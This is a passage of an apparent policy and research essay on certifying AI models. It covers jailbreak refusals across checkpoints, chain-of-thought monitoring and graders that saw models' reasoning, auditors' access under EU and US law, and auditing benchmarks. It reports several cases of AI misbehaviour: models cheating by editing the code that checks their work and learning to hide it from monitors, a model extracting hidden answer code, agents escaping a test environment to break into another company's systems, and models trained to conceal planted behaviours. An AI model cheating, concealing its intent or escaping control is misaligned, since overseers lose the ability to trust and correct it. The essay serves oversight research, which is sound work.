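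WildGuard's mistakes also weaken the evidence. It classified 52.8% of the responses to jailbreaks as non-refusals, but an audit by two of the researchers lowered the estimate to 27.8%. If WildGuard made the same mistake on similar responses from two closely related models, the models would look more alike than they are. The same two researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one. Their labels gave a gap of 0.156 between shared and separate runs, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294, while WildGuard's gave 0.203 on the same responses. This supports the direction of the result but leaves its size uncertain.

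### Why the certificate has to name a checkpoint

A certificate about the data itself, such as one ruling out exact copies of certain test questions, would apply equally to every model trained on that data. A certificate that a model lacks some precise knowledge might also extend to new training runs on the same data, because they would all lack the same documents, but confirming this would require testing several runs.

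A safety certificate that covers refusals has to specify a checkpoint. Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run on the same data may need its own red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and search for failures. Repeating only the post-training on the same base model changes refusals less, but even when only the order of the examples changed, a quarter of the most reliable jailbreaks were no longer among the most reliable. Real updates usually change the examples too, and Fraser and colleagues found that even harmless examples can weaken refusals considerably.

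Repeating automated tests for every new checkpoint need not take much computing. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, pretraining a model again took about 745 hours of computing on H200 chips and post-training took about 30, while generating and judging all its test responses took less than two. Human red-teaming would add labor costs, but testers could begin with the jailbreaks that worked on the previous version.

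## What knowledge of the training procedure adds

Repeating tests on each new checkpoint takes fairly few resources, but tests of the finished model cannot settle safety claims about how the developer trained it. One example is the claim that people can monitor a model's written reasoning because training never rewarded or punished that reasoning.

### Why it matters what a grader sees

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag plans to cheat or cause harm. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour, such as deception.

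Reinforcement learning can make the reasoning less informative. The model attempts each practice task several times, and a grader, which may be a simple program or another language model, scores every attempt. In simplified form, each attempt then changes the weights as follows:

change in weights ∝ (R − b) ∇ log p(z, y | x)

Here x is the task, z the reasoning, y the answer, R the score and b the average score for that task. Training makes attempts more likely if they score above this average and less likely if they score below it.

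Suppose a model cheats twice on a programming task by altering the program that checks its work, and mentions this in its reasoning only the first time. A grader that sees only the answers doesn't detect the cheating and gives both attempts 8 out of 10. Both scores equal the average, so the weights don't change. A grader that also sees the reasoning gives the first attempt 2 and the second 8. The average is now 5, so training makes attempts like the second more likely, and the model learns to cheat without mentioning it.

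OpenAI reported in 2025 that training a model's reasoning to meet set criteria, such as never considering a cheat, did not eliminate all misbehaviour and could cause the model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

Testing the finished model cannot reliably show whether this has happened, because a model that does not intend to cheat and one that has learned to hide its intent may both write reasoning that shows no sign of cheating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, relied on OpenAI's answers about training for its 2025 report on GPT-5. A year later, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it again received written answers from OpenAI, along with access to the model's raw reasoning.

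GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. But METR found it reassuring that such faults were easy to see, partly because OpenAI had avoided training against the model's reasoning. If these faults were visible, more dangerous tendencies probably would be too. METR might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to evade detection. The same test result can therefore be reassuring or worrying, depending on how the model was trained. METR considers it impossible to rule out learned evasion without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

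*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes a safety case with two parts. The developer shows first that the model has no dangerous abilities when it cannot write out its reasoning, and second that a monitor would detect any dangerous ability that depends on written reasoning. The second part fails if training has taught the model to write misleading reasoning.

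### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that graders saw models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, describes three cases at Anthropic in its critique *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether it wanted to keep Claude Opus 4's reasoning away from graders. For Opus 4.6, a technical error let graders see the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Another error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and had earlier affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This second error affected only office tasks, tasks that use a computer's graphical interface, and a few science and engineering tasks.

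Redwood Research acknowledged that Anthropic's risk report did not depend much on monitoring the model's reasoning. It also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding Anthropic's mistake of letting graders see that reasoning during training. OpenAI then built a program to detect such errors, scanned its earlier training runs, and found that some of its own graders had seen the reasoning too. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Well-informed outsiders had therefore been wrong about OpenAI's procedure, and OpenAI had not known about the error until it looked.

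OpenAI investigated whether the exposure had done any harm and found no easily measurable difference between the scores of graders with access to the reasoning and those without it. Its overall measure of monitorability also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

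Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure had caused. The remaining concern is about rare effects. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or about 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader had lowered the score only in those. Training might still have taught the model to stop mentioning the desire while barely changing the overall measure. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the model had learned to suppress something of this kind.

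To judge whether such weak pressure could add up, outsiders would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which is a commercial secret. Redwood Research wrote that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the documents a developer should have before continuing a large reinforcement-learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and was measuring monitorability during training. A safety case that relies on the rule about graders needs evidence that the training run followed it.

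### What an auditor would need to see

The table below draws partly on *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a proposal by Apollo Research. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

| Material | What it could reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Whether the program removes the reasoning before it sends an attempt to the grader | Whether the developer used this version |
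| Grader prompts | Whether the grader has instructions to judge the reasoning | What text the grader received |
| List of training environments (practice tasks with their scoring) | Groups of tasks that use their own scoring code | Tasks missing from the list |
| Run logs | The exact text each grader received and the score it gave | Anything the logging program did not record |
| Fine-tuning data | Reasoning that someone rewrote or selected because it looked harmless | How other developers trained the models that wrote it |
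| Record of decisions | What the developer changed after seeing worrying reasoning | Decisions that nobody wrote down |

Redwood Research thinks reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have exposed Anthropic's 8% error, if the reader had known to look for reasoning. The next table applies the same idea to the other errors, assuming that the auditor samples inputs at random from the whole run and recognises every exposure.

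| Share of attempts exposed | Chance that 100 inputs include one | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | About 200 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

An auditor can also test the graders directly. A program takes a random attempt, changes only the reasoning, and sends both versions to the grader. If the scores differ by more than the grader's usual variation, the reasoning is affecting the score. Redwood Research estimates that Anthropic would have needed a couple of person-weeks to build a process that catches most faulty environments before training.

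The list of environments matters because different teams often build different environments. Redwood Research speculates that Anthropic's error arose because many groups wrote their own scoring code and nobody was responsible for checking all of it. An auditor who read only the main reward program could miss an exception in the code for office tasks.

The decision record can reveal pressure on a model's reasoning even if no grader ever saw that reasoning. Apollo Research describes a developer who notices alarming reasoning during training and responds by fine-tuning the model on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Each fix may be sensible, but after enough of them the process becomes hard to distinguish from training directly against the reasoning. Apollo Research says nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable.

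A certifier would need similar material for other claims about training. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make with confidence. One is that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo agreed in November to examine this claim from inside OpenAI.

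### Other influences on the reasoning

The reasoning may be a poor guide to what the model will do even if no grader ever saw it. In the formula above, each update changes the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, so a score based only on the answer still affects the reasoning. A model that learns to write pleasing answers may begin to write its reasoning in the same way. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that this effect, or fine-tuning on the output of earlier models, matters more than the small amount of accidental grading. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), badly specified rewards can also make the reasoning harder to monitor.

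OpenAI's findings have become less encouraging. When it introduced its definition of monitorability, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect signs that a model may be hard to monitor: how well it can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes in that reasoning. Base models that predict text better and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

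The UK's AI Security Institute has seen a similar trend in its pre-release tests of models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A certifier would therefore have to measure each model's monitorability, even with perfect evidence about the model's graders. That procedural evidence would rule out one known reason for a misleadingly good result.

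### Dating a behaviour and finding its cause

Intermediate checkpoints let auditors see when a behaviour appeared. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, found persona vectors so early in Olmo 3's pretraining that post-training could not be their cause. Checkpoints can also preserve evidence that later training removes. Apollo Research argues that a tendency to scheme might be visible during post-training but not in the final checkpoint, either because training removed it or because the model learned to hide it.

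If two neighbouring checkpoints behave differently, the auditor can concentrate on the training between them. The amount of text to examine depends on how often the developer saved the model. Even Open-1B's checkpoints, which are unusually close together, are about 470 million tokens apart.

Published code lets auditors check how the training program chose and ordered the text, which matters because an attacker can do damage without changing the data. In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed with image classifiers and other small models that reordering ordinary training examples could slow learning or create a backdoor. An auditor would look for data-loading code that sorts or selects examples by anything other than the seed and the published mixture. Many developers save their best text for last, so an unusual order calls for an explanation but doesn't prove an attack. The explanation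 may matter for safety, because in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, safety text helped only when it came last.

Controlled retraining tests a suspected cause by changing one thing and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. For its 2023 paper on Pythia, EleutherAI went back to checkpoints from before the last 7% of training (about 21 billion tokens), replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and retrained models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. It retrained one of them again with the change covering the last 21%. The retrained models generally showed less gender bias on standard tests. The new pronouns are the most likely cause because the earlier training was identical, but a single run for each size cannot show how much of the difference was due to chance.

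Xiao and Aranguri used the same approach on a safety problem when they retrained Olmo 2 with some of its preference labels reversed. Outsiders could also use it to study graders by training two copies of an Olmo 3 checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, one with graders that see only the answers and one with graders that also see the reasoning. If the second copy cheated as often but admitted it less, they would have directly measured the harm of showing graders the reasoning. They would need several runs of each kind, and each run could take weeks, as Ai2's extra training for Olmo 3.1 did.

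### What open releases disclose about reinforcement learning

Closed developers publish very little about this stage. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI says that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking contains nearly the same general description, and an auditor could not learn from either passage what the graders saw.

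Among the fully transparent releases, BLOOM, Pythia and Open-1B had no reinforcement learning to describe. With Olmo 3, Ai2 published the practice tasks, the code and the checkpoints, so anyone can read how the code prepares an attempt for scoring and run the edited-reasoning test on the graders. The Apertus team published the charter that a language model used to score some answers.

The most useful evidence would be a record of the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, with the exact text each grader received and the score it gave. A release can count as fully transparent without this record, but an auditor who has only the code can learn only what the code should have sent to the graders. Rerunning the code would not recover the original attempts, because current methods cannot replay reinforcement learning exactly. The auditor may also lack the exact version of any grader that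 is a language model, the records of abandoned runs, and the reasons for changes during training.

Text from other models creates a further gap in what an auditor can know. Some of the worked reasoning in Apertus 1.5's fine-tuning data came from models whose developers have not published their training procedures. If graders saw those models' reasoning, the models may have learned to write reasoning that looks harmless, and Apertus could have learned the same style from their examples. An auditor could confirm from the Swiss team's records that it had never rewarded or punished Apertus's reasoning, but would still not know whether other companies had done so with the models that supplied the examples.

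### Statements of intent, liability and logs

A published procedure describes what the developer meant to do, which may differ from what it did. Anthropic and OpenAI both had good engineers and a reason to keep their models' reasoning away from graders, yet each trained several models before noticing its mistakes. Published code is better evidence than a written policy, but the developer may have run a different version. Apollo Research argues that developers have little commercial reason to search for scheming that is hard to observe, and that outsiders have no good reason to believe an assurance based on private records.

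Defenders of procedural evidence can reply that a developer who knowingly gives a certifier a false account may be liable to customers or investors and may face action by regulators. A certifier can strengthen this deterrent by asking a named executive to sign a precise statement, such as "no grader in this run received the model's reasoning", instead of a general promise to follow good practice. Liability does much less to prevent honest mistakes, and the known cases seem to have been mistakes or confusion.

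Logs can expose both lies and mistakes. OpenAI found its error by scanning earlier training runs, which it could do only because it had kept the necessary records. Its 2026 guidelines recommend storing transcripts of its agents' activity so that nobody can alter them later, for example in accounts that allow each file to be written only once. The same kind of storage would protect a record of what graders received, but it would not prove that the record was complete, because a developer could run part of the training without the logging program. To detect that, an auditor would have to compare the logs with other evidence, such as the number of training steps, the computing time used and the saved checkpoints.

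If the logs are complete, a certifier can report how large an error the audit could have missed. For example, a certifier who checked 30,000 random grader inputs and found no reasoning could put a 95% upper bound of 0.01% on the share of attempts whose reasoning reached the grader. The smaller of the two technical errors in Opus 4.6 affected a smaller share of attempts than that.

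## What auditors are allowed to see under current rules and agreements

Certification may need only confidential access to training data and grader records, since a developer could show them to a certifier without publishing them. The European Union has already written a law on that basis.

### Certificates for high-risk systems in the European Union

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets conditions for the data used to train high-risk AI systems. These systems include safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and systems with sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or identifying people by their faces. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, quotes the central conditions: the data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and developers must manage them in a way that suits the system's intended purpose.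 The summary in the European Commission's *Article 10* adds that the data should be free of errors and that the rules on managing data cover collection, preparation and bias.

These conditions resemble the ones AMLAS sets for pedestrian detectors, and assessors can apply them because a high-risk system has an intended purpose.

For some high-risk systems, an outside certifier called a notified body checks compliance before the system goes on sale. The procedure is in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, which reproduces part of the Act. The developer submits technical documentation and a description of its quality management. The notified body then has several ways to look further:

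- It receives full access to the training, validation and testing data, by remote connection if appropriate, as far as it needs them for its task.
- It can demand more evidence or more tests, and must run its own tests if the developer's do not satisfy it.
- It can visit the premises where the developer designs and tests the system.
- It can examine the model itself, including its parameters, but only after all other reasonable means have failed and only if it gives reasons.

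Under Annex VII, the certifier can read the data early on but can examine the weights only as a last resort. This order is surprising because researchers who write about audits usually treat access to the model as the starting point and access to the data as an extra. The certifier can still test how the system behaves without seeing its weights, so the rule mainly restricts white-box access.

The certificate names the developer, identifies the system and states any conditions. If the system changes in a way that could affect compliance, the notified body decides whether to add a supplement or require a new assessment. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain what was wrong with the data, and the developer has to retrain the system before applying again. The certificate is based partly on the training data, but none of the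 data has to be public.

But it covers a limited set of systems. Developers assess most systems with sensitive uses themselves, including those for recruitment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists the kinds of system that notified bodies can apply to assess. Apart from regulated products, the list includes only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions. A general-purpose language model cannot obtain this certificate by itself, although the list has a code for products built on one.

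The procedure is also not yet in force. The Omnibus postponed the duties for systems with a sensitive use to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its developer significantly changes the design, though developers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Nobody yet knows how thoroughly notified bodies will search training data, or whether they will have the staff to do it.

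### Products built on another developer's model

Confidential access works less well when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes a downloadable language model to help operate a medical device. The notified body may ask for the training data, but the firm can provide only its own fine-tuning examples because it has never seen the pretraining data.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information about the model to firms that build on it, but it exempts many open-weight developers. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the exemption applies if the licence is free and open-source and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The developer does not have to publish the training data to qualify. A firm might therefore be building on a model whose developer owes it no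 documentation about the data.

A fully transparent model would solve this problem because the firm could give the notified body the published data, even if the original developer refused to cooperate or no longer existed. This is a practical reason to publish the data, whether or not volunteers find faults in it.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

Article 53 gives the developer of a general-purpose model four main duties: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers that qualify for the exemption are free of the first two duties but must still publish the summary, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.

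The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token, which puts the larger Apertus 1.0 model below the threshold, at about 6.3 × 10²⁴ (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion). A developer that publishes everything about a model of this size has the same legal duties as one that publishes the weights and keeps the data secret, so the Act gives developers little reason to move from open weights to full transparency.

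The Commission can also demand information that the public does not receive. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* states that the Commission may ask a developer for its documentation or for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement and notes that developers who give incomplete or misleading answers face fines.

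If the answers are not enough, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through an API or other technical means, "including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added more detailed rules in July. The Commission may request the weights, the source code, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it is running. It may ask a developer for every level of access that its own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did, so that the developer doesn't learn the tests.

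The regulation does not mention training data. A developer could argue that a dataset is not part of a model, so a right of access to the model does not include it. The Commission could reply that some employees can read the data, that its list of examples is open-ended, and that it can request additional information under Article 91. The Commission seems to have the better argument when it needs the data to assess compliance, but no published decision has settled the question.

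The Omnibus gives the AI Office further powers when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, as with most well-known chatbots. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy books and data, and question staff. They can also order the company to keep documents and appoint outside auditors. A company that resists may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. However, a company may keep its training data and most of its engineers outside the EU, where officials have no power to enter buildings.

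None of these powers over general-purpose models leads to a certificate or other statement that a model is safe, even when the developer passes an evaluation. An evaluation may end with a fine, and in urgent cases the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market. If the Commission has never investigated a developer, that does not mean the developer has passed an evaluation.

### Rules in the United States

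Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. Like the EU's rule on summaries, it does not give auditors access to the data or a way to check the summary against it, and it does not create a certificate.

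Another Californian law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, explain that the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had no duty to report this under SB 53 because the definition is narrow.

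Two other Californian bills were introduced in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Legislators revised both before the governor signed them in September 2026. A register or licence can help a customer judge whether an auditor is qualified and independent, but the auditor still needs the developer's consent or a legal power to see the training data.

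New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups, which requires the results but no knowledge of how the developer built the tool. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. The White House accord with leading AI companies is voluntary, so an auditor cannot use it to demand data or records.

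| Rule | Who may look | Training data | Training procedure | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (Annex VII) | Notified body | Full access where needed | Documentation and visits | Yes, for one system |
| EU, general-purpose models | The Commission and its experts | Not named, but perhaps obtainable | Source code and employee-level access | No |
| EU public summary | Anyone | Summary only | Little | No |
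| California, AB 2013 | Anyone | Summary only | Little | No |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Independent auditor | No right of access | No right of access | No, but a published audit summary |

### Confidential inspections so far

The best-known private inspection of a language model's training data came from a lawsuit The New York Times filed against OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles. OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search the data on computers it provided. In a November 2024 letter to the court, the lawyers wrote that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results stored on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names, so the lawyers had to repeat a lot of work.

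The newspaper's lawyers did not think OpenAI had done this on purpose. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that they had requested, and denied that any files were lost. Either way, the inspectors relied on the company they were investigating to provide the computers and software and to keep their results safe. The case shows that a developer can open secret training data to an opponent without publishing it. But the inspectors had an easier task than a safety auditor would, because they knew which articles they were looking for. They also needed a lawsuit to get access.

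The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was much shorter. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not send prompts to the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. In the report, published in August, METR still described how hundreds of agents had coordinated the attack through a message board they were not supposed to have. Outsiders could not have learned this from a published model or dataset, because the evidence was in OpenAI's internal records.

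The agreed questions limit what readers can conclude. If the investigators had noticed signs of a different problem, six days might not have been enough to pursue it, and OpenAI could have redacted the details. Such an agreement can produce reliable answers to the listed questions, but a certifier would need the freedom to add questions after seeing the evidence.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI said it would do the same. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and OpenAI later reached an agreement with Apollo Research. Embedded evaluators could follow a training run from week to week instead of reconstructing it afterwards. They could also read grader inputs, logs of failed runs and internal discussions, some of which no developer publishes.

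Evaluators who depend on a developer for a desk, a contract and continued access may also become too close to the company, and they have reasons to avoid conflict with it. Goyal and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. What evaluators may publish is also in dispute, as Reuters reported in October.

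Jacob Charnock and colleagues (2026) proposed a scale for comparing such arrangements. It separates three things that people often combine under "access": how far evaluators can get into the model, what information they receive about it (including its training data), and how much time they have. Its levels range from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The investigators at OpenAI would score well on some kinds of information but badly on access to the model and on time.

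Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) instead grade how much confidence an audit justifies. Their four assurance levels run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. A certificate could usefully state both the access grade and the assurance level, since an auditor with excellent access may have had only a week to use it.

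### What more access buys

Goyal and colleagues measured how much three resources help an auditor: how many of a model's internal layers the auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can send, and the size of the auditor's own analysis program. They call the number of queries "data", but their experiments did not give auditors any training data. In each experiment, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job.

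One task was to measure unfairness. The probe had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |

The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps. With a reasonably large probe, increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. An auditor of hiring tools in New York City would probably gain more from extra test cases than from seeing the weights.

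Another task was to detect a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. It did better when also given the model's raw score and internal layers, because a false answer is harder to disguise across several layers. This improvement depends on the developer showing the auditor genuine internal values. An auditor with a copy of the weights can avoid that problem by running the model independently, and anyone can get a copy when the weights are public.

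The last task used four large language models, with 24 to 72 billion weights, that sometimes lied because they were instructed to. The probe had to identify the lies. The table gives its average score, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1. The figure for 100 conversations without internals is calculated from the reported improvement.

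| What the probe could see | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

One layer with 100 conversations was slightly better than 3,000 conversations with no layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. If these results hold more widely, a developer could give auditors most of the benefit of white-box access by sharing only part of what the model computes.

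But the probes learned to recognise one kind of lie. With the most data and full access, they scored 0.99 on that kind and an average of 0.67 on kinds they were not trained on. When models lied by deliberately choosing a different answer under pressure, two of the probes did no better than chance. More conversations often made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse. A certifier could not use such a probe to vouch for a model's honesty in general. Goyal and colleagues plotted the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen by performance on the test questions, so their charts somewhat overstate how well the probes work.

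In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to a safety audit. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour. An auditing agent, itself a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5), investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

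| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus changing the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the agent's tools had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

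The last three methods are black-box. A second language model helped the agent by generating a wide range of prompts for them, and without this help the methods were no better than chat. White-box tools improved the results for some models but did not match the best black-box methods.

Auditors may still need the weights. The agent often failed to use the white-box tools or could not separate useful signals from noise, and a more capable agent or a human expert might do better. Two of the best methods also require control over the exact text that enters the model. Commercial interfaces do not always allow this, but anyone who can download the weights has that control, so access to weights can help even an auditor who never looks at an internal layer.

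The success rates also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The method using plain text found it in more than 80% of attempts when the models had learned it from documents describing it. When the models had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the advantage of the best tools largely disappeared. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model, which a certifier would need to know.

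### An experiment on the value of training data

Neither of these projects measured how much training data helps. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. That result is encouraging for supporters of access, but it doesn't show how much the data contributed, because the successful team also had the weights.

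A better experiment could start from AuditBench, because Sheshadri and colleagues published the training data for their models. Researchers would randomly assign auditors to groups with the same time and budget. One group could only chat with the models, a second could also search the training data, a third could chat and use the weights instead of the data, and a fourth could do all three. A fifth group would receive only a written summary of the data, like those European law requires, to test whether a summary is a useful substitute for the data.

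The search would have to be realistically difficult. For the models that learned from conversations, half of the 6,000 fine-tuning examples demonstrated the hidden behaviour, so an auditor who read ten at random would have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one that did. If researchers mixed the same 3,000 examples into 10 million ordinary ones, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have only a 26% chance. Researchers should also include behaviours that leave no readable sign in the data, like the preferences hidden in lists of numbers, and models with no hidden behaviour.

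The result would be a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each kind of access. If searching the training data worked barely better than chatting with the model, a certifier would have little reason to require data access when checking for hidden behaviours. If it worked much better, regulators could justify demanding the data from closed developers too.

### Publication compared with confidential access

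The usual argument for publication is that more people can look. If each examiner independently has a probability q of finding a fault, the chance that at least one of N examiners finds it is:

P(found) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each examiner has a 1% chance of finding a given problem, three examiners have about a 3% chance of finding it and 100 have about a 63% chance. But publishing the data doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. LAION-5B was public for a long time before anyone reported the abuse images in it. Examiners who use the same search tools will also tend to miss the same things, so the hundredth examiner adds less than this calculation suggests.

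Under the formula, adding reviewers also doesn't help if they all lack the relevant record. One auditor inside Anthropic could have found the company's larger grading error by sampling grader inputs, but any number of outsiders would miss such an error in a public release that omitted those inputs. More people can examine a public release, but they are limited to the materials it includes, while confidential access can let a few people request whatever they need.

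An auditor's independence is harder to secure when access is private. Under the EU's rules, the Commission considers whether an expert has had a contract with any developer during at least the previous 12 months, and the expert must declare any interests. Developers may object to an expert they consider biased, but the Commission decides. It is harder for notified bodies to be independent, because the developer chooses and pays them. An outsider studying a public model needs no permission and can publish an unwelcome result, but may not be able to afford the necessary computers.

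Confidential access protects privacy and trade secrets better than publication does. A certifier can examine medical records, licensed books or human conversations that the developer has no right to publish. NVIDIA, for example, could show a certifier the Nemotron data that it is not allowed to redistribute. The developer also avoids revealing its methods to competitors or giving authors evidence for a lawsuit. If the certificate required publication, some developers would probably choose poorer data that they could publish, and others would not apply.

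Zingg and colleagues suggest that the best choice for some uses may be an intermediate one, a model with public weights and a public procedure but closed data. A certifier could inspect the data in private and publish a hash of the data, the searches it ran and the number of matches. Outsiders could test the weights and read the code. If a court or a second certifier later obtained the data, it could use the hash to confirm that the files were the same, then repeat the searches. Until then, everyone else would have to trust the certifier's account of what the files contained.

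## How publishing a model changes the risk to be certified

A certifier who inspects a closed model can expect the developer to keep control of it afterwards. The developer decides which version runs, filters requests and answers, watches for misuse and can switch the model off. Once the weights are public, nobody has that control. The fifth premise is that the evidence meets the certificate's standard. For a published model, that standard has to allow for what other people may do with the weights.

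### What the certificate covers after release

The certifier can identify a checkpoint by its hash, but many people will run a different file. Users often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Engineers from outside companies tried this before the release of Apertus 1.5. Xu and colleagues report that 8-bit versions worked almost as well as the original, but the smaller model produced invalid numbers when part of it was stored in one 4-bit format. Each compressed copy has its own hash, so a certificate for the original file would not cover it. The certifier could also test the most popular compressed versions and list their hashes.

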